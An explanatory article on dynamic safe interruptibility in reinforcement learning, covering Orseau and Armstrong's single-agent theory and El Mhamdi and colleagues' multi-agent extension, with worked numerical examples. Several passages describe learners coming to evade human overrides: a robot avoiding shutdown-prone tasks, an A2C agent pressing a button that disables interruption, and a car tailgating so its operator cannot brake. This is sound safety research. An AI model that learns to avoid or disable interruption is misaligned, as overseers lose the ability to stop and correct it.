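# Dynamic safe interruptibility in multi-agent reinforcement learning

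## Background: learning from reward, interruptions and several learners

Dynamic safe interruptibility is a property that some groups of learning machines have. It concerns what the machines learn when a person overrides one of them, for instance by braking a self-driving car. All of them keep learning afterwards, and they may learn to prevent such overrides, exploit them or depend on them. A group has the property if overrides neither stop it from trying every combination of actions nor change what any member learns from a given step. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) introduced this definition, extending an idea that Orseau and Armstrong had developed for a single learner in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

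### Learning from reward

Both papers are about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. If the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action, the setting is a Markov decision process. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

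The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

total = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward.

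Many agents learn by keeping a table of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the agent's running estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, the standard algorithm of this kind, corrects one entry of the table after every step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Then

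Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in the outer brackets is the target. It combines the reward the agent has just received with its present opinion of the best it can do next.

Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, and the best action in the new state has a Q-value of 3. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 2.17. Repeated updates carry information backwards from rewards to the actions that led to them. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a corridor of three cells and a reward of 1 at the far end, using γ = 0.9 and α = 1. After the first run, only the last cell has a positive value, 1. The middle cell has a value of 0.9 after the second run, and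 the first cell has 0.81 after the third.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value might never discover a better one. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise picks the action it currently rates highest. Designers often shrink ε towards zero so that the agent eventually acts on what it has learned.

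This leaves a gap between what the agent does and what it ought to do, and learning algorithms differ in which of the two they estimate. The Q-learning target contains a maximum, so it refers to the best next action whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Q-learning can therefore learn the value of the best policy from data that some other policy produced, even a poor one, as long as the data keep covering every action in every state. Researchers call this off-policy learning. Sarsa, a close relative, replaces the maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent really takes next:

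Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′))

Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including random moves. In the example above, suppose the agent's next action is exploratory and has a Q-value of 1. Sarsa's target is then 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.99, whereas Q-learning raised it to 2.17. In ordinary training this difference fades as ε goes to zero, because the agent's behaviour approaches the best policy it knows and both algorithms converge to the same answer, but interruptions do not fade in this way.

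### Interrupting one agent

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1, because its designers consider carrying more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. The average reward for a trip is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so a robot that learns from these outcomes will come to stay inside. The shutdowns were meant only to keep the robot out of the rain, but they reverse the designers' ranking of the two jobs. Any shutdown rate above 40 per cent would have the same effect.

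(The figures compare whole jobs. In Orseau and Armstrong's diagram, going outside is a separate step with reward 0. If sorting took one step and a trip two, the robot would average 0.6 per step indoors and 0.5 outdoors even in fine weather, and would stay inside regardless. The example needs a round of sorting to last as long as a trip.)

On Orseau and Armstrong's diagnosis, the robot goes wrong because the shutdowns look to it like part of the task. An earlier proposal of Armstrong's was to pay the agent a compensating reward after an interruption. The 2016 paper leaves rewards and observations alone and overrides the agent's behaviour instead, so that in the record of its experience the agent appears to have chosen a different action. Three things specify such an interruption:

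- The initiation function I looks at the current situation and determines whether an interruption is called for. It might respond to a cliff edge nearby, or to a signal from an operator's remote control.
- The interruption probability θ is the probability that the agent then obeys.
- The interruption policy π_INT is the behaviour the agent follows when it does obey, such as stopping or backing away.

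If π is the agent's own policy, the policy it carries out is a mixture:

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

The parameter θ is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button. With θ = 0.9, the robot obeys nine presses in ten on average. θ is part of the agent's design, and Orseau and Armstrong warn against confusing it with how often people press the button. A robot should not keep ignoring some presses forever, so the theory requires θ to rise towards 1 over time.

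Putting the robot into this framework shows the reason for not starting at 1. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Going outside earns 0 and leads to a dry or wet yard with equal probability. In either yard, the robot can earn 1 by carrying a box or 0 by coming back empty-handed. A wet yard triggers an interruption, and the interruption policy is to come back. Each job is a separate run without discounting, and exploration is rare enough to ignore.

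Under Q-learning, an interrupted trip lowers only the robot's estimate for coming back empty-handed, because that is the action recorded. Carrying a box in the wet yard keeps the value of 1 that the robot learned when it did not obey. Q-learning assumes the best action in each yard, so it values going outside at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which still beats sorting. Sarsa averages over what the robot actually does in the wet yard, so it values going outside at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ), or 1 − θ/2. Once θ passes 0.8, this drops below the 0.6 for sorting and the robot stays indoors. If the robot had obeyed every time from the start, it would never have carried a box in the wet yard. The value of doing so would have stayed at its initial 0, and even Q-learning would have valued the trip at 0.5. The robot therefore has to disobey occasionally early on to learn the task it would face without interruptions.

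Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility makes that last idea exact. It compares the discounted reward expected from time t onward under the agent's own policy π with that expected under the best possible policy. Both expectations allow for interruptions before t but assume none afterward. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which the gap between the two expectations shrinks to zero with probability 1 as t grows. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

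An agent can satisfy the definition without doing as well as it can under interruption. The Q-learning robot keeps making trips that bring in about 0.5 on average when it could get 0.6 by sorting. The lower reward is the tradeoff for a robot that has no reason to avoid the operator. The definition also assumes that the designers chose the right rewards, and it preserves the task those rewards specify even if they chose badly.

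Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under conditions that are mostly the standard ones for convergence: finitely many states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state despite the interruptions, and its own policy must become greedy in the limit. The result holds because, with enough exploration, the Q-values converge to the optimal ones whichever policy generated the data, and an agent that acts greedily on optimal values acts optimally.

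Sarsa does not satisfy even the weaker version of safe interruptibility. The proof uses a world with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, an agent that tries to do this gets less than 1.75. Repeating b in the first state is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, because the agent never enters the state where it can be interrupted. Sarsa learns the value of interrupted behaviour, so it settles on b. In the uninterrupted task, the value of this policy stays 0.2 below the optimum at every step.

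A slightly modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, fixes this. When it computes its target, it draws the next action a′ from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption has just forced a different action. The agent still takes the forced action, but that action no longer affects the estimated value of the action before it. For the warehouse robot, the target for going outside in the rain again includes the value of carrying a box. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible under the same kind of conditions as Q-learning. They also prove the weaker property for a modified version of an idealised, uncomputable agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, so indifference to interruption is not limited to simple learners.

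The theorems concern agents that learn with tables, but the same contrast between on-policy and off-policy learning has appeared in neural networks. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) placed an agent in a small grid where the way to the goal ran through a cell that, half the time, held the agent in place until the episode ended. A button on a detour switched this off. They trained two deep-learning agents for a million steps each. As the theory predicts, A2C, which is on-policy, learned to take the detour and press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, ignored it. The effect on A2C's score was small, a difference of 4 where reaching the goal gives a reward of 50.

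Q-learning is safely interruptible only if it learns about the action that was carried out, so Rainbow's result depended on which action the program recorded. When the agent proposed to move left and the interruption made it push upward against the wall, the program had to record "up", and Leike and colleagues had to alter their code to ensure this. If it had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that moving left sometimes gets it stuck, and the interruption would have been part of the task again, as it was for the robot in the rain.

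### Several agents

All of these results assume that a given action in a given state always has the same probability of leading to each outcome. From any one agent's point of view, this stops being true when other agents are learning in the same environment.

The standard model for several learners is the Markov game. At each step, all m agents observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The combination of their choices is called the joint action. The state and the joint action determine the next state and a reward for each agent. The rewards may be identical, as in a team, or opposed, as in chess. El Mhamdi and colleagues use this model throughout, with finitely many states and actions. They give each agent a separate interruption triple, so an operator can interrupt one agent and leave the others running.

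An agent in a Markov game can store Q-values in two ways. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and stores a Q-value for each joint action in each state. An independent learner stores Q-values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The joint table is far more informative, but its size grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and five actions each, a joint-action learner needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 entries per state, while an independent learner needs five. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that many applications use independent learners for this reason, or because agents cannot observe one another's actions, and that this often works in practice, although no general theorem guarantees it.

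The smallest useful example is a matching game that El Mhamdi and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Two agents, a and b, each choose 0 or 1. Both receive a reward of 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. There is only one state and γ = 0, so a Q-value is an estimate of the next reward. A joint-action learner keeps four Q-values, which settle at 1 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and at 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), however b plays. If a is an independent learner, it keeps only two Q-values, one for playing 0 and one for playing 1, and their correct values depend on how b plays.

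Suppose b prefers 1 and explores with ε = 0.2. Half of its random moves also land on 1, so it plays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. For a, playing 1 is then worth 0.9 and playing 0 is worth 0.1. If b learns to prefer 0, the two values swap. The rules of the game have not changed, and a's only sign of a difference is that its rewards have dropped. Because b is also learning from a, the values each agent is trying to learn change partly because of its own behaviour.

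Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. In a game with many states the same thing happens to transitions as well as to rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* writes the probability that agent i sees of moving from s to s′ after its own action aᵢ as

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

Here a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of all the other agents. The sum is over every combination of those actions, and the product multiplies the other agents' probabilities of choosing them. The function T is fixed, but Tᵢ changes whenever the other agents learn, because their policies πⱼ change. Tᵢ also changes when an operator interrupts one of them, since that agent then follows a mixture of its own policy and π_INT. Interrupting other agents can therefore change the environment of an agent that is never interrupted, even if that agent keeps correct track of its own actions.

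Orseau and Armstrong's definition is hard to apply here because it compares an agent with the optimal policy. In the matching game, a has no optimal policy independent of b, because playing 0 is best if b plays 0 and worst if b plays 1. A definition could instead require the agents to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone, but El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that learning agents are not generally guaranteed to converge to one, even in simple games. Nobody could prove that most multi-agent algorithms meet a definition based on where learning ends up. Their own definition therefore concerns whether interruptions alter a single learning step.

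## Two cars on a narrow road: learning from someone else's interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues introduce the multi-agent problem with two self-driving cars on an endless road that is too narrow for overtaking. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind. Both cars learn as they drive, with a positive reward for reaching their destination quickly and a negative reward for being too close to the car in front. If nobody intervenes, they learn to drive as fast as they can while leaving a large gap between them.

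Adam, however, often takes control of his car to brake, while Bob never touches his controls. When Adam brakes, both cars slow down, because Bob's cannot pass. But Adam does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car is therefore held up only when it has kept its distance. It learns to follow more closely than it should, since the penalty for doing so is smaller than the reward it loses by slowing down. With Bob's car so close behind, Adam is then afraid to stop his own.

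### When tailgating pays

The paper gives no numbers, but some invented ones show what the example depends on. Suppose Bob's car earns 1 on a step when it drives fast and 0.2 on a step when it drives slowly, and following closely costs 0.3. Suppose also that it looks only at the next reward (γ = 0). If Adam brakes on a fraction p of the steps on which Bob's car keeps its distance, keeping its distance earns on average

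(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p

Following closely always earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because Adam never brakes when the other car is close. Keeping a distance earns 1 − 0.8p, where p is the fraction of steps on which Adam brakes, so following closely is better when p exceeds 0.375. For example, keeping a distance earns 0.84 if Adam brakes on a fifth of the steps, but only 0.6 if he brakes on half of them.

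This result depends on Adam's fear, which lets Bob's car influence how often he brakes. If he braked equally often whatever Bob's car did, following closely would earn 0.7 − 0.8p, always 0.3 less than keeping a distance. Frequent braking would then slow the journey but give Bob's car no reason to tailgate.

The fraction p also depends on how reliably Adam's car obeys him. Suppose he tries to brake on half of the steps on which Bob's car keeps its distance, and his car obeys with probability θ. Then p = 0.5θ, and tailgating becomes the better choice once θ passes 0.75. Since θ has to rise towards 1 during training, the cars could drive properly for a long time before Adam's car became obedient enough for the problem to appear.

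The designers' penalty of 0.3 is enough for the task they had in mind, in which keeping a distance earns 1 and tailgating earns 0.7. With a penalty above 0.8, tailgating would never earn more than keeping a distance, however often Adam braked. But to choose a safe penalty, the designers would have to predict how often passengers will brake and what will make them hesitate. Designers cannot predict everything, which is largely why operators need overrides.

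The change can also happen quickly. Suppose Bob's car is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1. It starts with the correct values for a road without interruptions, 1 for keeping its distance and 0.7 for following closely. If Adam brakes on five steps in a row, the value of keeping its distance falls to 0.92, 0.848, 0.783, 0.725 and then 0.672. Following closely now has the higher value, so Bob's car moves up. Adam stops braking, the car receives a reward of 0.7, which matches its estimate, and only a random exploratory move will make it drop back. A run of five can occur even if p is well below 0.375, although in that case exploration will eventually correct the mistake.

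### Why a guarantee for each car is not enough

El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that giving each car a learning algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own would not help. In the worked example, Adam would still lose the use of his brake even if both cars had such an algorithm.

If Adam's car ran Q-learning, his braking would not mislead it, as Orseau and Armstrong proved for a single learner. This guarantee doesn't help with Bob's car, which is never interrupted. Its initiation function is 0 in every situation, so it always follows its own policy. Safe interruptibility requires it to learn what would be best if it were never interrupted again, which is already its situation. Given how the car in front moves, tailgating is best once p passes 0.375. Q-learning learns to tailgate, and a more efficient algorithm would learn it sooner.

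The record also contains no error that a better algorithm could correct. Bob's car did keep its distance and did then go slowly, but the record doesn't include the reason. In the data available to Bob's car, Adam's braking is simply part of the environment, like a bend in the road.

A car cannot avoid this by ignoring the vehicle ahead, because it has to adapt to other traffic. If Adam's car regularly slowed down by itself before sharp bends, Bob's car ought to learn that. But Bob's car must also distinguish a manual override from ordinary driving, or at least keep the override from changing its estimates. The paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues considers two solutions. Bob's car could be a joint-action learner, or it could discard the steps on which Adam brakes. The second requires Bob's car to receive information about when interruptions occur. A conference reviewer liked the example but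 noted that vehicles of different brands might not exchange this information unless a common standard required it.

### Three kinds of harm

El Mhamdi and colleagues stress the loss of the override. Suppose the road is snowy and Adam's car is going so fast that it may crash at any turn. Adam wants to brake, but Bob's car is too close. The designers had not included snow in their model, and interruptions were supposed to let a person deal with such omissions.

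Adam still has full control in the sense that his car would brake at once if he told it to, even with θ equal to 1, so the car would pass a test of obedience. A log of his interventions might even look encouraging, because he would be braking less and less often. To detect the problem, an engineer would have to ask why Adam was braking less, or notice how close the other car was whenever he chose not to brake.

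The second harm is that Bob's car has learned to drive dangerously. Even if Adam never braked again, the front car might stop by itself for an obstacle. Bob bears much of this risk although he has never interrupted anything. *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (Brouet, 2017), an article from the authors' university, EPFL in Switzerland, reports a slightly different version from Hendrikx, one of the four authors, in which the second car becomes confused about when to brake and may either stay too close or drive too slowly. In the numerical example above, the car tailgates without being confused. After enough steps, the estimates that lead it to tailgate are accurate averages of what has happened to it.

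Bob could try to solve the problem by taking over and dropping back whenever his car got too close, which would let Adam brake again. But if Bob's car records the action carried out, as Q-learning requires, each intervention adds another observation of what happens when it keeps its distance. With p = 0.5, Adam brakes half the time, so the estimate stays near 0.6 and the car closes the gap again as soon as Bob stops intervening.

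The third harm is that the habit can outlast the interruptions. Suppose Adam stops braking permanently, so keeping a distance earns 1 on every step. Bob's car still has an estimate of 0.6 for it and tries it only when exploring. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.01, the car keeps a distance about once in 200 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, three tries raise the estimate to 0.64, 0.676 and 0.708, so the car recovers after about 600 steps.

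That figure is optimistic because the standard convergence theorems require the learning rate to shrink. If the estimate is a plain average over 3,000 earlier tries, the car needs just over 1,000 new tries to raise the estimate above 0.7. At the same exploration rate, this takes more than 200,000 steps, and more if exploration is also shrinking. If the designers switch exploration off when training ends, the car never stops tailgating, even though the interruptions it learned to avoid no longer occur.

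### A hostile operator

In a second version of the example, Adam is malicious and wants Bob's car to learn a dangerous behaviour. He can deliberately use the same braking pattern, slowing down when Bob's car keeps a safe distance and driving on when it comes close. With the numbers used here, he only needs to brake on two steps in five, because keeping a distance then earns 0.68 on average and tailgating earns 0.7.

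Bob's car receives the same rewards whether Adam is frightened or hostile, provided Adam brakes in the same situations and equally often. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the two problems have the same solution. Adam's motives cannot affect what Bob's car learns from a step if his braking does not affect it.

They therefore say that their kind of safe interruptibility makes learning systems "resilient to Byzantine operators". The adjective comes from research on unreliable computer networks. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes several generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals follow an agreed procedure, which has to work even though the traitors "may do anything they wish", including sending different messages to different people. A Byzantine component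 is one that may behave arbitrarily badly, and a Byzantine operator is a person who may interrupt the agents in the worst possible way.

The two settings limit the enemy differently. Lamport and colleagues let traitors say anything but have to limit how many there are. If messages are oral, so that traitors can alter what they pass on, agreement is possible only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. El Mhamdi and colleagues allow every operator to be hostile, but operators can only decide when to interrupt an agent and what it does while interrupted. They cannot falsify rewards, change the state an agent observes or rewrite its Q-values.

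Their claim is also only about learning. A hostile Adam can still cause a crash by slamming on the brakes, even if the interruption doesn't affect what anyone learns. He can also influence which situations the cars encounter. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that interruptions can cause agents to update some actions more often than others, and that this may push the agents towards one equilibrium when several are possible. In the matching game, for instance, an operator who keeps forcing one agent to play 1 might lead the pair to settle on 1 when they would otherwise have settled on 0. "Resilient" therefore has to mean that the operator cannot corrupt what the agents learn from a given step, even though he can still influence the outcome.

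*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018), which shares three authors with the 2017 paper, studies a stronger adversary, a third party who interferes with what the agent perceives. It states that earlier work on interruptibility, including the 2017 paper, had not assumed any adversaries. This refers to adversaries of that kind, so it does not retract the Byzantine claim. In the 2018 paper's example, someone broadcasts false traffic reports to lure a self-driving car onto a small forest road for an ambush. A car that always takes the route it rates best is easy to lure, so the paper proposes that the car keep choosing other routes with some fixed probability, even though it would sometimes arrive later.

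Åslund and colleagues suggest that their adversary could also target the operator, for example by slipping music that encourages speeding into the car's playlist. Without noticing the manipulation, the person inside might become less willing to intervene. As with Adam, the override would still work, but the person would not use it. If the music is the cause, no rule about how the car learns from braking can fix this. Åslund and colleagues list dynamic safe interruptibility as one of five conditions for a safe learner, alongside requirements about resisting an adversary and avoiding unsafe actions.

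### Shuttle buses in Sion

The example was fairly close to the researchers' own surroundings. In 2016 the Swiss bus operator PostBus and the city of Sion began a trial of automated shuttles on public roads, with support from EPFL and others. The shuttles carried about 54,000 passengers there, according to *Rapport final SmartShuttle Uvrier 2019* (Imstepf and Neubauer, 2022), which covers a later trial in the nearby village of Uvrier. In that trial two shuttles ran at the same time, each with a safety driver on board. PostBus has since moved to newer vehicles, and Swissinfo's *Swiss Post’s self-driving taxis to carry passengers from 2027* describes tests in eastern Switzerland that began in June 2026, again with safety drivers.

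When Brouet asked about applications, El Mhamdi said that reinforcement learning works well if mistakes have minor consequences, but that safety ruled out using it in the Sion shuttles with full autonomy and no human supervision. He suggested simulating the shuttles and the city, letting the algorithm learn there, and then installing the trained version, with a low exploration rate, in a self-driving car.

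His colleagues made stronger claims. Guerraoui told Brouet that AI "will always seek to avoid human intervention". The two-car example does not support so general a claim, because Bob's car has no lasting reason to tailgate if Adam brakes on less than 37.5 per cent of the steps. Maurer said that safe interruptibility can work however complicated the system is and however many robots it contains. The paper's theorems cover agents that store their Q-values in tables, in environments with finitely many states that every agent observes fully, and a shuttle in city traffic does not meet those conditions.

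El Mhamdi's plan would spare passengers most of the random moves that a learner makes early on. But if the car kept learning on the road, a low exploration rate would not stop it from learning from Adam's braking. Suppose the simulation has taught Bob's car the correct values, 1 for keeping its distance and 0.7 for driving closer. On the real road, the car keeps its distance because it rates that action highest, so it meets Adam's braking from the start. Five brakings in a row still lower its estimate for keeping its distance to 0.672, below the 0.7 for driving closer. The low exploration rate then becomes a disadvantage for Bob, because the car will rarely drop back and find out whether Adam has stopped braking.

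## What dynamic safe interruptibility requires

Bob's car learned to tailgate because Adam's braking changed what it learned from keeping its distance. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a definition that rules out this kind of change at each learning step. Its two conditions must both hold for every initiation function and interruption policy, including the worst a hostile operator could choose.

### The two conditions

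Write Qₜ for the Q-values of all the agents at time t, and Qₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ for those of agent i alone. The agents act under interruption and learn from the resulting record of states, actions and rewards. The group is dynamically safely interruptible if:

1. There is a sequence θ rising to 1 such that, for every state s, every joint action a and every time T, the agents take a in s at some time later than T.
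2. For every agent i, every time t and every possible table of values q,

P(Qₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ = q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾ = q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

In the second condition, aₜ is the joint action if agent i is a joint-action learner, and its own action if it is an independent learner.

The first condition requires the agents to try every joint action in every state infinitely often. As with the warehouse robot, this can fail if θ is 1 from the start. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a suitable θ exists if exploration decreases slowly enough.

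The second condition is that knowing θ must not help us predict the next Q-values once we know the agents' current Q-values, the state and the action. Bob's car violates this condition. With the invented rewards used earlier, it earns 1 for keeping its distance on a clear road and 0.2 when Adam brakes. Suppose its estimate for keeping its distance is 1, its learning rate is 0.1, and Adam tries to brake on half of these steps. The estimate then drops to 0.92 with probability 0.5θ and otherwise stays at 1. The probability of a drop is 10 per cent if θ is 0.2 and 40 per cent if θ is 0.8, although the car's current Q-values, state and action are the same in both cases.

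If Bob's car were a joint-action learner, it would store one value for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on and another for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes. The second combination always earns 0.2, so its update is the same for every θ. Interruptions that make Adam's car brake would only make that combination more common.

El Mhamdi and colleagues derive three properties from the definition:

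- Interruptions do not prevent exploration.
- From any given experience, each agent learns the same thing as it would if nobody could be interrupted. This follows from the second condition, because θ = 0 describes a group without interruptions and the update has the same distribution for every θ.
- Interruptions create no new fixed points. A fixed point is a set of Q-values that the learning rule leaves unchanged on average. If the distribution of the next Q-values does not depend on θ, neither does their average, so the fixed points are the same with and without interruptions.

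The third property excludes outcomes created by interruptions, such as a learned preference for tailgating in the car example. When Bob's car is an independent learner, its fixed point is 1 − 0.4θ for keeping its distance and 0.7 for tailgating. Without interruptions, the first value is 1, so the car cannot settle on a preference for tailgating. When θ exceeds 0.75, the first value falls below 0.7 and the car can settle on that preference. The property does not guarantee that the agents will reach a fixed point.

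### Learning rules that do not depend on θ

Checking the second condition directly would require working out the distribution of every update. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore introduce neutral learning rules, which are easier to recognize. A rule is neutral if its formula does not use θ and each experience it learns from is independent of θ, given the state, the joint action and the Q-values.

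Q-learning is neutral. Its formula does not contain θ, and each experience consists of the state, the joint action, the reward and the next state. An interruption can change the joint action, but the rules of the game alone determine the reward and next state that follow from it.

Sarsa is not neutral, because its experiences also include the agent's next action, and an interruption may have forced that action. Take the numbers from the earlier example, with an old estimate of 2, a reward of 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. In the next state, one action has a Q-value of 3 and the other has a Q-value of 1. Suppose an operator always calls for an interruption there, which forces the action worth 1, and the agent explores with ε = 0.2. Left to itself, the agent would choose the worse action with probability 0.1. The three algorithms then produce these updates:

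| Algorithm | New estimate of 2.17 | New estimate of 1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | always | never |
| Sarsa | probability 0.9 − 0.9θ | probability 0.1 + 0.9θ |
| Safe Sarsa | probability 0.9 | probability 0.1 |

Under Sarsa, the probability of the lower estimate rises from 0.1 without interruptions to 0.55 when θ is 0.5. Safe Sarsa is neutral because it draws the next action from the agent's own policy, so the probability is the same for every θ.

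A neutral learning rule and enough exploration guarantee dynamic safe interruptibility for a single agent, but not for every group of agents. Bob's car used Q-learning and still failed the second condition, because neutrality is defined in terms of the joint action and an independent learner records only its own action.

### Why the definition leaves out optimality

One agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and a group of learners may never reach an equilibrium even without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore chose a definition that doesn't depend on agents reaching an optimal policy or an equilibrium.

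Convergence can fail even in simple games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. Yet according to *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025), independent Q-learners playing this game may never converge to an equilibrium and may instead start to oscillate after millions of steps.

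*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out Hart and Mas-Colell's results on the limits of uncoupled learning, in which each agent adjusts to its own payoffs and the others' actions without knowing the others' payoffs. No smooth, memoryless uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. But with a memory of two rounds and some randomization, agents can converge to a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, in every game that has one. The results therefore show which features a learning rule needs and do not rule out convergence altogether.

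Computation is a further obstacle. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) study a weaker goal, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents' policies may be correlated and no agent would gain by committing in advance to a different policy. Under a standard type of computational hardness assumption, they prove that independent learners cannot find accurate equilibria of this kind in polynomial time in every discounted Markov game. They also give an algorithm that finds them, with a time bound between polynomial and exponential.

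### Games in which independent learners do converge

Since 2017, researchers have proved convergence for several classes of games, and for some of these one could at least state a definition based on optimality.

In two-player zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so all equilibria have the same value and "playing as well as in equilibrium" has a clear meaning. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm for players who see only the state, their own actions and their own payoffs. If both use it, the policies they are actually playing approach equilibrium. The total that the two players could gain by deviating shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4), where t is the number of steps, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps, compared with more than 500 times as many at the previous best rate for this setting. The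 theorem assumes that the expected time to reach any state is bounded, whatever policies the players follow.

One could therefore require interrupted players in a zero-sum game to learn equilibrium policies for the game without interruptions. Zhang's theorem does not show that they would, because it assumes that both players carry out the policies the algorithm chooses. A second result of Zhang's suggests that they would not: if the opponent's policy converges, the algorithm learns the best response to it. This property is normally desirable, but the policy of an opponent who is interrupted at every step, with θ rising to 1, converges to π_INT, so the algorithm would learn the best response to π_INT.

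For instance, the matching game becomes a contest if a wins 1 from b when their choices match and nothing when they differ. In equilibrium both choose at random, and a wins 0.5 per round on average. If an operator forces b to play 1 at every step, Zhang's algorithm leads a to play 1 all the time as θ approaches 1. This wins almost every round while the interruptions last, but if they stop, b can switch to 0 and a will win nothing. Player a has adapted its play to the interruptions, and an algorithm that is better at adapting to opponents does so more thoroughly.

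Teams, in which all agents receive the same reward, have a common optimum. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gave the first proof that independent learners can reach it when the environment is random and changes state. The agents alternate between using Q-learning to evaluate their current policies and, on a slower timescale, searching for better ones, comparing recent rewards with the highest reward they believe possible. A definition of dynamic safe interruptibility could require a team to find its optimal joint policy despite interruptions. But an interrupted teammate can make a good joint policy look bad, so the paper's proof would need a new argument to cover this case.

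*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) shows that such methods may tolerate little disruption. It considers algorithms that aim to maximize the group's total payoff using only an agent's own past actions and payoffs. One player is stubborn and always plays the same action, much as an agent does if an operator keeps forcing it into one action and θ is close to 1. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the best outcome and gives each player 0.5. Even if the stubborn player always cooperates, the other learns to defect, because this earns it 0.8, and the total falls from 1 to 0.8.

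Shah and Marden prove that no algorithm of this type copes with a stubborn player in every game where the players' payoffs are sufficiently interdependent. Their theorem applies while the stubborn player is present, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's definition concerns what an agent would do if interruptions stopped. The theorem therefore does not rule out an optimality-based definition for teams, but it suggests that agents would need information beyond their own payoffs to satisfy one.

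Potential games are more general than teams. The agents may have different rewards, but a single function, the potential, tracks how much any agent gains when it alone changes its policy. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) covers games in which this holds approximately. Each agent sees one realized cost per step and updates its policy during play. The paper bounds how much agents could gain by deviating, averaged over time. The main part of the bound shrinks roughly as T^(−2/15) over T steps, so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. Some error terms do not shrink with time.

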